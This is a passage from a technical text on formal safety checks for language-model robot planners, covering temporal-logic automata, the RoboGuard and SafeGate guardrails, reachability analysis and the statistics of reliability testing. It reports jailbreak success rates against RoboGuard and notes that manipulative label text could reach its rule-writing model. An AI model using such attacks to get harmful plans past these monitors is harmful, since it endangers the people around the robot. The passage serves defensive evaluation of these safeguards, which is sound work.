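Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. The most common version in robotics, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a plan as a single sequence of steps and adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every step. $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$, read "p until q", means that $q$ is true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before it.

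Let $o$ be true at any step where the robot opens a drawer, $c$ where it closes one, and $d$ where it drives. The rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(o \rightarrow (\neg d \;\mathbf{U}\; c)\bigr)$$

or, whenever the robot opens a drawer, it does not drive until it closes one. Because "until" requires the closing to happen eventually, a plan that simply ends with the drawer open also breaks the rule.

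Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as it reads the plan. This one needs three states: clear, drawer open, and rule broken. Suppose a porter asks for gloves and the planner forgets to close the drawer:

| Step | Skill call | True at this step | Automaton state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to drawer 6 | $d$ | Clear |
| 2 | Open drawer 6 | $o$ | Drawer open |
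| 3 | Grasp the gloves | none | Drawer open |
| 4 | Go to the handover table | $d$ | Rule broken |
| 5 | Put the gloves down | none | Rule broken |

The automaton finds the violation at step 4, before the robot has moved. The check can reject the plan and have the robot ask a person, insert the missing step itself, or send the planner a message such as "step 4 drives away from an open drawer". The planner would probably add "close drawer 6" before step 4, and the check would start over.

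*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) tells the language model which step of a rejected plan failed and which rule it broke. On block-stacking problems with a limit of 20 attempts, language models produced noticeably more valid plans with this feedback than when told only that the plan was invalid, though success still fell as the number of blocks grew. SafePilot guarantees that any plan it releases obeys the rules, but it can't guarantee that it will find one. If the storeroom planner uses up its attempts, the robot should ask a person.

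### Whole plans and single steps

The corrected glove plan obeys the drawer rule, but the robot may still be unable to carry it out. The robot has only one arm, and its gripper is full after step 3, so it can't close the drawer if the "close a drawer" skill needs an empty gripper.

A plan validator is a conventional program that checks plans written in a planning language such as PDDL. It starts from the initial facts, checks that each action's preconditions hold, updates the facts after each action, and checks at the end that the plan has reached the goal. Language models make many mistakes that such a program can catch. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote plans directly for a logistics domain, and only 42% of GPT-5.2's plans and 56% of Claude 4.6's succeeded. Stronger models have appeared since, so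 those figures are probably out of date.

A program can also check one action at a time while the robot works. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues put an LTL automaton between a planner and a simulated household robot. The automaton checked whether each action was allowed, and a language model only explained any violations to the planner. The planner, a 2023 version of GPT-4, obeyed the rules in 56% of runs when it had up to five rules in its prompt and no check. With the check and expert-approved formulas, it obeyed the rules in all runs and still completed 98% of its tasks.

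The next experiment tested up to ten rules on a real four-legged robot. With more than five rules, the planner that had them only in its prompt broke at least one in every run, while the version with the check broke none. This shows why important limits shouldn't exist only in a prompt, even though a current planner would surely follow ten rules better than a 2023 model did.

Xu and colleagues point out that checking one action at a time can lead a robot into a dead end. The drawer rule lets the storeroom robot open the drawer and grasp the gloves, but the robot then can't drive because the drawer is open, and can't close the drawer because its gripper is full. A validator that checks the whole plan would have prevented this. However, it has to predict the result of every skill, and the prediction is wrong whenever a drawer jams or an item is missing. The storeroom robot therefore needs a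 check of the whole plan before it starts and another before each action.

Another system, SELP, applies the rules even earlier. It restricts what the language model can generate so that the plan follows rules taken from the command, according to *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). Obi and colleagues object that this assumes the command itself is safe.

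### Fitting rules to the scene

A hospital can write the rule "never drive away from an open drawer" once and use it for years. "Don't harm anyone" has to be spelled out for each situation, because what the robot must avoid depends on who and what is nearby.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to make general safety rules specific. This model receives the rules, a description of the robot's skills, and a map of places and objects. It reasons through each rule and writes linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas for the current scene. If the storeroom map showed a fire door next to parking place 3, it might translate "keep emergency exits clear" into "never wait at parking place 3". A conventional program then checks the plan against the formulas. If the plan fails, the program replaces it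 with behaviour that satisfies them.

The second model never receives the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly. In the storeroom, however, manipulative text on a label could still reach the model if the robot copied text from labels onto the map.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against deliberate misuse, in three types of simulated environment. Without RoboGuard, the most effective attack they tried made the robot carry out harmful plans in 92.3% of trials. With it, the rate was 2.3%, rising to 5.2% when the attacker could observe RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero. RoboGuard blocked no safe tasks, but only ten were tested. These rates are weak evidence of how well RoboGuard would catch the storeroom planner's accidental errors, such as a forgotten drawer, because the harmful requests mostly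 concerned obvious dangers.

SafeGate, built by Obi and colleagues, starts checking a command before there is a plan. A language model lists the command's hazards at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the person being served. At each level it considers physical, psychological and operational hazards, as well as harms that appear later. It must also list missing information, such as what is in an unlabelled bottle. A conventional program matches each hazard to a human-written template, then authorises the command, rejects it or asks for clarification. If a hazard has no template, the program requests a new one.

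For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the templates into a task contract with three parts. Invariants must hold throughout the task, for example "the robot carries no more than 5 kg". Guards must hold before a particular action, such as "all drawers are closed" before driving. Abort conditions stop the task, for example if someone reaches into the shelf where the arm is working. Before the robot moves, a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, helps check the plan against the contract. A monitor then checks again before and after every action. After a violation, the monitor rejects all further actions. This prevents the planner from overriding the monitor, but it also means the robot could not close a drawer left open in the aisle, which would stay open until somebody came.

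The researchers compared SafeGate with other methods on a benchmark of 230 commands they wrote themselves. In the rows for GPT-4o and Gemini, the models judged the commands from a prompt alone.

| Method | Unsafe commands accepted, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 |

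RoboGuard's 39% and 2.3% are both plausible because they come from very different tests. The benchmark contains many commands whose danger comes from missing information or later consequences, and RoboGuard's general rules didn't cover these dangers. The benchmark also tested RoboGuard on commands, although RoboGuard was designed to check plans. A developer who quoted only one of the two results would mislead the assessor.

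SafeGate's rate of zero is encouraging, but with 100 commands the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The same team wrote the benchmark and the hazard templates, which probably helped. The remaining commands were ambiguous, and SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. These numbers measure only how well SafeGate screens commands. Obi and colleagues give no figures for the contracts and the monitor, reporting only that they were useful in trials on a real robot.

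### Checking the movement itself

Linear temporal logic (LTL) rules about skill calls represent "go to shelf 3" as a single event, so checking a plan against them doesn't show whether the robot's base will clip a trolley on the way.

Reachability analysis addresses this by computing a set that contains every state the robot could enter while following its plan. If $\hat R_k$ is the set of possible states at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $f$ describes how the robot moves, and $W$ contains all the disturbances the designers allow for, the next set must satisfy

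$$\hat R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x,u_k) + w \;:\; x \in \hat R_k,\; w \in W \,\}$$

The check accepts the plan if none of these sets overlaps an obstacle. Suppose the storeroom robot knows its position to within 2 cm, and each step adds up to 1 cm of error. After five steps it could be up to 7 cm off course, so the check would reject a path that passes 6 cm from a shelf. If a plan passes the check, the robot will not collide with an obstacle as long as its errors stay within the assumed limits.

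In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) estimated the movement of small robots from recorded data instead of an equation. If GPT-4o's commands could lead to a collision, the software tried to adjust them. If that failed, the robot used its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop. The robots had no collisions. Each analysis took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and steps, which was faster than the language model could supply plans. But the proof assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot detects all of them immediately. Porters move, so the storeroom robot would still need its protective stop.

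Researchers can also try to verify the neural network that controls the robot. Large models are far too large for current verification tools, so Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, verify only a small part of the system. In their system, FEARL, a large model reduces the camera images and the instruction to a short list of context numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units uses these numbers and sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, to choose the action. The verifier searches for regions of sensor readings and context numbers in which the small network chooses safely. Inside a certified region, the action is safe even if the large model has misunderstood the scene. Outside these regions, a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions.

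| Simulated task | Share of inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

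In 18 runs on a real indoor robot, the shielded version had no collisions and reached its goal 61.1% of the time. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs.

The certificate is weaker than "certified" suggests. The verifier works by sampling, and its settings allow up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of steps with an unsafe action is then at most

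$$\rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted error of 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share of inputs, and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot concentrates on some inputs. The lowest possible value of $\bar d$ is 1, for a robot that encounters all inputs equally often. For the custom indoor model, the bound is therefore at best 0.005 × 0.789, or about 0.4% of steps. That simulated robot chose an action every quarter of a second, so the guarantee would permit about 57 unsafe actions an hour. The real number may well be close to zero, as the tests suggest, but the proof doesn't come anywhere near the dangerous failure rates that a performance level requires.

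FEARL also can't handle semantic hazards. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup near the edge of a table, which distance sensors can't identify. In the storeroom, FEARL would mainly prevent collisions, which the certified scanner and brakes already do.

### What a proof covers

RoboGuard is proven to output a plan that satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposes. Ravichandran and colleagues note that safety then depends on whether the formulas match what the designer means by safe. Every proof in this field is similarly limited, because it covers only the rules as written, a model of how the robot behaves, and the state of the world as the robot perceives it.

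A plan can satisfy the drawer rule in a model where closing a drawer always works, but break it in practice. Suppose a glove box sticks up and stops the drawer 10 cm short of closing. The skill finishes its motion and reports success, the automaton returns to "clear", and the robot drives off with the drawer partly open. The perceived state can also be wrong. If a porter opened drawer 2 by hand, the automaton stays in "clear" because it only tracks drawers that the robot opened.

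The methods differ in what they take for granted:

| Method | What it checks | When | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | Preconditions, effects and goal | Before the robot starts | The planning file describes the storeroom correctly |
| Safety Chip | The next action against LTL rules | Before each action | The robot's knowledge of the state is perfect |
| SafePilot | The whole plan against logical and temporal rules | Before the robot starts | The reviewed formulas and the model of each action are right |
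| SELP | The plan against rules from the command | During plan generation | The command is safe |
| RoboGuard | The plan against rules for the current scene | Before the robot starts and after map updates | The map is accurate and the generated rules are suitable |
| SafeGate | The command, the plan and each action | Before planning and throughout the task | The hazard list and the templates are complete |
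| Reachability analysis | All states the robot could enter | Repeatedly while driving | Obstacles stand still and the sensors detect them all |
| FEARL | The outputs of a small network | Before deployment, with a shield in operation | The sensors are properly calibrated |

The experiments often make these assumptions true by design. In the household simulation, for example, Yang and colleagues read the state of every object directly from the simulator, and on the real robot they assumed nothing would fail mechanically. A 100% safety rate under those conditions shows that the automaton works, but not how often a real robot would misjudge whether a drawer is shut.

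Some of these gaps are easy to close. The check could read a switch on each drawer to determine whether it is closed, whoever opened it. The developer could then rely on the switch, which engineers know how to test, instead of the assumption about the skill. It is harder to find a sensor that can confirm "this box contains 5 ml syringes". A barcode reader could help, as long as the label matches the contents.

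### Errors in the rules

Even an experienced developer can write a formula that doesn't mean what she intended. The drawer formula, for example, only requires the robot to close *a* drawer, so a plan that opens drawer 6 and then closes drawer 2 passes. The developer needs a separate formula for each drawer.

SafePilot's navigation example contains a subtler one. The English rule is "You should have been to C and D before you go to G", where the letters stand for cities. The LTL version is

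$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\neg g \;\mathbf{U}\; (c \wedge d)\bigr)$$

where $g$, $c$ and $d$ mean that the driver has already reached the city. Since "until" requires its second part to come true, the formula forces every driver to visit C and D, including those who never go to G. In the example the driver has to reach G anyway, so the difference has no effect. On another trip, the check would reject a perfectly good route. A weaker form of "until", which doesn't require the second part ever to happen, would match the English. For the drawer rule the stronger form is right, because the robot should never finish with a drawer open. The English wording of a rule doesn't always settle which form is right, so the choice needs somebody who knows the rule's purpose.

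When Yang and colleagues used formulas that a language model had translated and no expert had checked, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 84% in a room-navigation task and to 94% in a task with household objects. The robot also completed fewer tasks, 76% instead of 98% in the navigation task. Wrong rules can therefore let dangerous plans through and also block safe ones. RoboGuard's remaining failures also came from its rules. The second model missed some rules that involved complicated timing and some that depended on subtle meaning, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

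Planning files have the same weakness. In the 2024 Planetarium benchmark, 94.4% of the planning problems GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. A validator would have accepted plans for most of the wrong ones. Newer results are better, though not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues used extra training and feedback from a planning program to improve Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Among its files with valid syntax, the share that were solvable rose from 9.7% to 80.7%. They report that the resulting plans agreed with reference plans 81.2% of the time, but cases where both files failed count as agreement, so the figure isn't a clean measure of correctness. For the larger current models, they report success at writing plans directly, which doesn't show how often those models would write a correct file.

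Automatic repair can introduce errors into a planning file. Jiang and colleagues describe a file that left out a connection between two places, so no vehicle could make the delivery. After feedback from the planning program, the model added the connection, which did exist in that example. In the storeroom, a connection might be missing because builders have closed the aisle. A model trying to make the file solvable could put it back, and the search would then produce a valid plan through the closed aisle. Repairs should be allowed to change only what came from the nurse's request, never facts from the map or the stock database.

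The developer can test formulas like other software, by collecting plans that should pass and plans that should fail and comparing the results. For short rules, a program can list every possible case. With two drawers to open or close, plus driving and "anything else", there are six kinds of step and 1,296 sequences of four steps. If the program printed the sequences that the formula accepts even though they leave a drawer open, she would find the mistake with drawer 2 immediately. A program that didn't distinguish between the two drawers would miss it. These tests can't find a rule that nobody thought of, so the hazard analysis has to come first.

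### When a language model writes the rules

People can't write a formal rule for every situation in advance. A language model can draft one in seconds, but it may make the same mistakes as the planner. In RoboGuard's tests, both the planner and the model that wrote the rules were GPT-4o. If GPT-4o fails to identify a stack of boxes as unstable, it may plan to pull out the bottom one and also fail to write a rule against it. The unsafe plan would then pass the formal check because it breaks none of the rules.

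In Safety Chip and SafePilot, a language model drafts the formulas, a human expert reviews them, and the same formulas apply to every later plan for the same task. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Because the model writes the rules before any plan is checked, it is helping with development in the terms of TR 5469, and the finished check is conventional software that engineers can verify.

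RoboGuard's model writes new formulas during operation, and nobody reviews them. If the robot relied on those formulas to prevent injuries, the model would be making decisions inside a safety function, which is usage level A1 in TR 5469. The developer would have moved the problem from the planner to the check without solving it. SafeGate partly shares this problem. A conventional program makes its final decision, but that program authorises a command unless the language model has listed a hazard or missing information that triggers another rule. If the model overlooks a hazard, the program can therefore approve a dangerous command.

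The quality of rules written by a language model can also depend on the model's settings. In a simulated office building, Ravichandran and colleagues found that 4.3% of misuse attempts got past RoboGuard. That rose to 12.8% when the model that writes the formulas had to do so without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its sampling was also made more random. More random sampling made no difference when the model reasoned first. If a supplier updated a model without notice, the quality of its rules could change, just as a planner's plans could.

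A reasonable compromise is to let the language model add rules but never remove any. If $\varphi_H$ stands for the rules people have reviewed and $\varphi_M$ for the model's additions, the check accepts a plan only if it satisfies

$$\varphi_H \wedge \varphi_M$$

No plan that breaks a reviewed rule can pass, whatever the model writes. The safety argument depends only on the reviewed rules, $\varphi_H$. The model's additions may catch a few more dangerous plans, and at worst they could block safe ones.

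### The cost of blocking safe plans

SafeGate blocked 6 of 83 safe commands, or 7.2%. At that rate, the storeroom robot would wrongly refuse about 1.4 requests an hour. RoboGuard blocked 25% of the same commands, which would be about five an hour.

These refusals soon outnumber the real dangers. If a share $p$ of all plans is dangerous, the check catches a share $s$ of those, and it wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the safe ones, the proportion of alarms that are genuine is

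$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, a check that catches every dangerous plan but also blocks 7.2% of safe ones would give staff about 720 false alarms for every real one. For at least half of the alarms to be genuine, the check could block no more than about one safe plan in 10,000. This limit gets lower as the planner improves, because fewer of its plans are dangerous.

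The storeroom would probably do better than the benchmark because its requests are repetitive. A fixed rule that wrongly blocks a common request will block it every time, so the developer will hear about it within a day. Missed dangers are harder to discover because nobody complains about a rule that didn't trigger. But false alarms add up across rules. If ten independent rules each block 1% of safe plans, together they block nearly 10%.

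Even rare interventions can make a robot fail more often. In Corsi and colleagues' indoor test with a vision-language-action model, the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A replaced action can send the robot back to where it started or leave it facing a wall.

Blocking a safe plan can also cause harm indirectly. A nurse who has to fetch the gloves herself spends less time with patients. After enough pointless refusals, staff will look for ways around the check, perhaps by rewording requests until one gets through. If the robot has an override button, they will start pressing it out of habit, even for the one alarm in 720 that is genuine.

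The developer can limit this disruption by choosing a milder response than refusal where the rule allows it. For the open drawer, the check can insert the missing step, which delays the porter by a few seconds even when the step wasn't needed. If the planner names an item that doesn't match the order, the robot can ask for clarification. The check needs to refuse only plans that no small change could make safe, such as carrying a heavy box over someone's head. Before connecting the check to the robot, the developer can run it on several thousand logged plans and read every one it would have blocked.

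## Calculating how much testing a claim needs

Any plan check will miss some dangerous plans. A developer who relies on a check has to state how often this happens and support that figure with evidence. For a planner, the evidence comes mainly from tests, and the amount of testing needed grows quickly as the claimed rate falls.

### The failure-free test rule

Suppose a planner produces dangerous plans at a constant average rate of $r$ per hour, and one dangerous plan doesn't make the next more or less likely. The probability that it produces none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. If the developer observes $T$ hours without a dangerous plan, she can rule out the rates that would make such a clean record very unlikely. With the usual 5% threshold,

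$$e^{-rT} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

To claim a rate below $r$ with 95% confidence, she therefore needs about $3/r$ hours without failure. Here, 95% confidence means that a planner with a true rate of $r$ or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20. For 99% confidence, she needs about $4.6/r$ hours.

To support a claim of no more than $10^{-6}$ dangerous plans an hour, the storeroom robot would need to run for 3 million hours without producing one. That is 60 million plans, or about 342 years for one robot working day and night. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the same 3 million hours for software that must fail less than once in a million hours, and 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

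The $10^{-6}$ figure is the upper limit for PL d. It is only an illustration here, since no standard sets a rate for a planner outside the safety functions. The developer may be able to justify a much higher rate if the worst remaining outcome is a bruised shin. A three-month trial with one robot, about 2,200 hours, would support a claim of fewer than one dangerous plan every 730 hours.

A hundred robots could finish the 3 million hours in 3.4 years, but only if nobody changed the model or the prompt during the test. To have a good chance of passing, the planner would also need a true rate of dangerous plans well below the claimed rate. A planner with half the claimed rate would finish the test without producing a dangerous plan only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the claimed rate would do so 74% of the time. If the planner produced one dangerous plan, the developer could extend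 the test to 4.7 million hours and still make the same claim, as long as there was no second one. In practice, the developer would correct the fault and restart the count for the corrected planner.

### Exact bounds for small samples

Most robotics experiments count trials instead of hours. If $k$ of $n$ independent trials fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability is the value of $p$ that satisfies

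$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the failure probability $p$ at which a result as good as the one observed would happen only 5% of the time. With no failures in $n$ episodes, it is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating controllers that learned by trial and error, uses the bound to convert a count of failed episodes into a reliability claim and to calculate in advance how many episodes a claim will need.

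| Trials, all successful | Failure probability the trials can't rule out | Equivalent at 20 plans an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | One failure every 12 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | One every 22 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | One every 52 minutes |
| 604 | 0.5% | One every 10 hours |
| 60 million | 0.000005% | One every million hours |

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, note that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only 83.2%. This is slightly lower than the 86.1% implied by the table because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. The one-sided bound is appropriate for a safety claim because only the upper limit on failures matters, but a developer should state which bound she used.

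The 604 trials come from *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), in which language models translated written requirements into engineering models. Only 51% of the first attempts met the formal rules, but all 604 did after automatic feedback. Even this unusually large sample without failures supports a claim of only about a 99.5% success rate, and only for cases like those in the study.

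Robot experiments are usually much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that reported tests on real robots, 19 never stated the number of trials. Where papers gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was ten. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to generate robot controllers, also ran ten trials for each method and task. For ten successes out of ten, it reports an interval of 72% to 100% using Wilson's approximation, but the exact lower limit is 69%. The difference hardly matters when comparing methods, but an approximation that is slightly optimistic at 100% success is a poor choice for a safety case.

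### Why correlated trials count for less

These bounds assume independent trials, but robot trials often share a room, an object or an operator. In *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a robotic endoscope searched for targets outside its camera's view. The repeated trials used three phantoms (physical models of body parts). The robot failed to find the target in 2 of 18 attempts under dry conditions and 5 of 18 under wet ones. More attempts on the same phantoms would estimate the failure rate on those three more precisely, but would provide little evidence about a fourth.

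A common correction estimates how many independent trials the correlated ones are worth. If each request runs $m$ times and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same request, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the storeroom developer runs 100 requests 30 times each and finds no dangerous plan in 3,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.1%. If runs of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 194 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1.5%. If she has removed all variation between runs, the 30 repetitions of each request are identical, so she has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The formula describes the spread of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures.

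Gao and colleagues count a 1,000-step episode as one trial and recommend analysing results by task, run or site. For a claim about objects a robot has never handled, Abuelsamen counts objects instead of attempts, and calculates that estimating the success rate to within ten percentage points takes 93 objects. The storeroom developer should likewise use her test budget for new requests and new scenes.

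Long trials have the same problem. A hundred robots in one hospital share a stock database and hear the same abbreviations, so a confusing new product name could mislead all of them in the same week.

### What a plan check buys

If the planner produces dangerous plans at a rate $\lambda$ and the check misses a fraction $m$ of them, dangerous plans reach the robot at a rate of $\lambda m$. If the check independently stops 99.9% of them, the robot can meet the target of $10^{-6}$ per hour even if the planner produces one dangerous plan every 1,000 hours. Showing that the planner does no worse than this takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, which is four months for one robot, compared with 342 years to test the $10^{-6}$ target directly.

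The developer also has to show that the check catches 99.9% of dangerous plans. For 95% confidence, it must catch all of $n$ dangerous plans, where $0.999^n \le 0.05$, so $n$ is about 3,000. The planner produces one every 1,000 hours, so waiting for 3,000 would take 3 million hours, the same testing time she started with. She saves time only by creating dangerous plans on purpose, for example by deleting "close the drawer" from good plans or swapping shelf numbers. These plans have to resemble the planner's real mistakes, but people tend to invent the same mistakes they thought of when writing the rules.

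Two claims that each have 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true. To reach 95% for both together, a tester would need about 3,700 hours of testing and 3,700 dangerous plans.

The calculation also assumes that the check's errors are unrelated to the planner's. Suppose a share $c$ of dangerous plans comes from a misperception that the check shares, such as a map that still shows a closed aisle as open. The check passes all of these plans, so the planner needs

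$$T \approx \frac{3}{r}\,\bigl[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,\bigr]$$

failure-free hours. The table uses $r = 10^{-6}$ and a check that misses 0.1% of the other dangerous plans.

| Share of dangerous plans from a shared misperception | Total share missed | Failure-free hours for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 18,000 |
| 5% | 5.1% | About 150,000 |
| No check at all | 100% | 3,000,000 |

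With shared misperceptions at 5%, the requirement is about 17 robot-years of testing. Better rules would hardly reduce it, because even a check that caught every other dangerous plan would still leave about 150,000 hours of testing. Separate sensors would reduce it much more. If switches on the drawers and barriers across closed aisles cut shared misperceptions to 0.5%, the requirement would fall to about two robot-years.

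The developer could easily overlook this if she makes test plans by editing good ones while the map and the stock database stay correct, because none of those plans contains a shared misperception. The check could then catch all 3,000 and still stop only 95% of dangerous plans in the storeroom. She also has to corrupt the scene description, by moving stock without updating the database and closing aisles without updating the map. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that, in robots generally, an outdated estimate of the surroundings can cause errors in both the planning and the filter meant to stop unsafe actions.

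Experience with duplicate software also gives little reason to assume that failures are independent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by separate programmers, on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If separate programmers make related mistakes, a planner and a check that read the same database probably will too.

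Butler and Finelli also show how an ordinary test can miss joint failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and a majority vote controls the machine. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ an hour, more than 300 times too low. Measuring the joint failure rate directly takes as long as testing the whole system.

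### Why testing can't show very low rates

Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with aircraft, where the target was a failure probability of about $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 such computers running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below $10^{-7}$ an hour "ultrareliability". The storeroom target of $10^{-6}$ is less strict than that, so demonstrating it would be extremely expensive but possible in principle.

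Testing, fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The extrapolation would be even weaker for a language model, because a change to the prompt or the training can add faults while removing others.

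Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If all failure rates seem equally likely at first, then after $T$ hours without failure the probability of another $s$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{T}{T+s}$$

After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%. To be 99% sure that the next year will be failure-free, the developer would first need 99 failure-free years.

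Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free rule to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. As with the planner, a software update during those years would raise doubts about whether the miles already driven still count as evidence.

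Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the aircraft rate takes over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one with a single input a month. The storeroom planner also receives inputs fairly rarely, at one request every three minutes. If a server can generate a plan in five seconds, 100 servers could generate 60 million plans in about five weeks.

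Somebody would still have to decide which of those plans are dangerous. At ten seconds a plan, this would take people about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A program could do it faster, but the developer would have to prove that it misses no dangerous plans, and a program that recognised them all could itself serve as the plan check. The hospital also makes only about 175,000 requests a year, so nearly all of the 60 million requests would be invented, and their mix might not match what nurses ask for.

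### Operating history and IEC 61508-7

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the same calculation, based on failure-free operation, to past use of existing software, so that operating experience can count as evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood call the annex's information sparse and sometimes misleading, and say that many developers apparently want to "put in the numbers" and declare their software good enough for a SIL. This generally doesn't work, because few operating records meet the conditions the calculation depends on.

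| Condition | Storeroom planner |
|---|---|
| Future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones | Fails when stock, staff or wording changes |
| The output depends only on the current input | Possible if the software builds each prompt from scratch, but not if the planner keeps notes |
| The probability of failure stays constant | Fails after a change to the model or prompt |
| The record includes every failure | Unlikely, because most dangerous plans cause no accident |
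| No unrecorded factor affects the result | Doubtful, since server load can change a plan |

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical to that in past use, because even a small difference can matter. For example, some critical programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in past use but a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the program fails repeatedly despite its excellent record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning, but it stopped working properly soon after they switched on a GPS jammer.

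They also require deterministic software. This seems stricter than necessary for the arithmetic, because a planner that samples at random can still have a constant probability of failure over a fixed mix of requests. Random sampling is therefore a smaller obstacle for the storeroom planner than changing requests and missing records. If staff noticed only half of the dangerous plans, the developer would need 6 million hours with no reported dangerous plans instead of 3 million. She should have people review a random sample of logged plans to measure how many dangerous ones normal reporting missed before she uses any operating hours as evidence.

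### What prior evidence adds

Operating hours are rarely the only evidence. A short conventional program may also come with a proof, a code review and a careful development record. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors count this evidence without assuming more than it supports. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one version that combines an operating record with evidence that the software contains no faults.

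Suppose the evidence justifies a prior probability $\theta$ that a plan check has no dangerous fault at all. Nobody knows how often it would fail otherwise, so the calculation makes the most pessimistic assumption, which is that a faulty check fails just more often than the claimed rate $r$. After $T$ hours without failure, the probability that the true rate is below $r$ is then at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-rT}}$$

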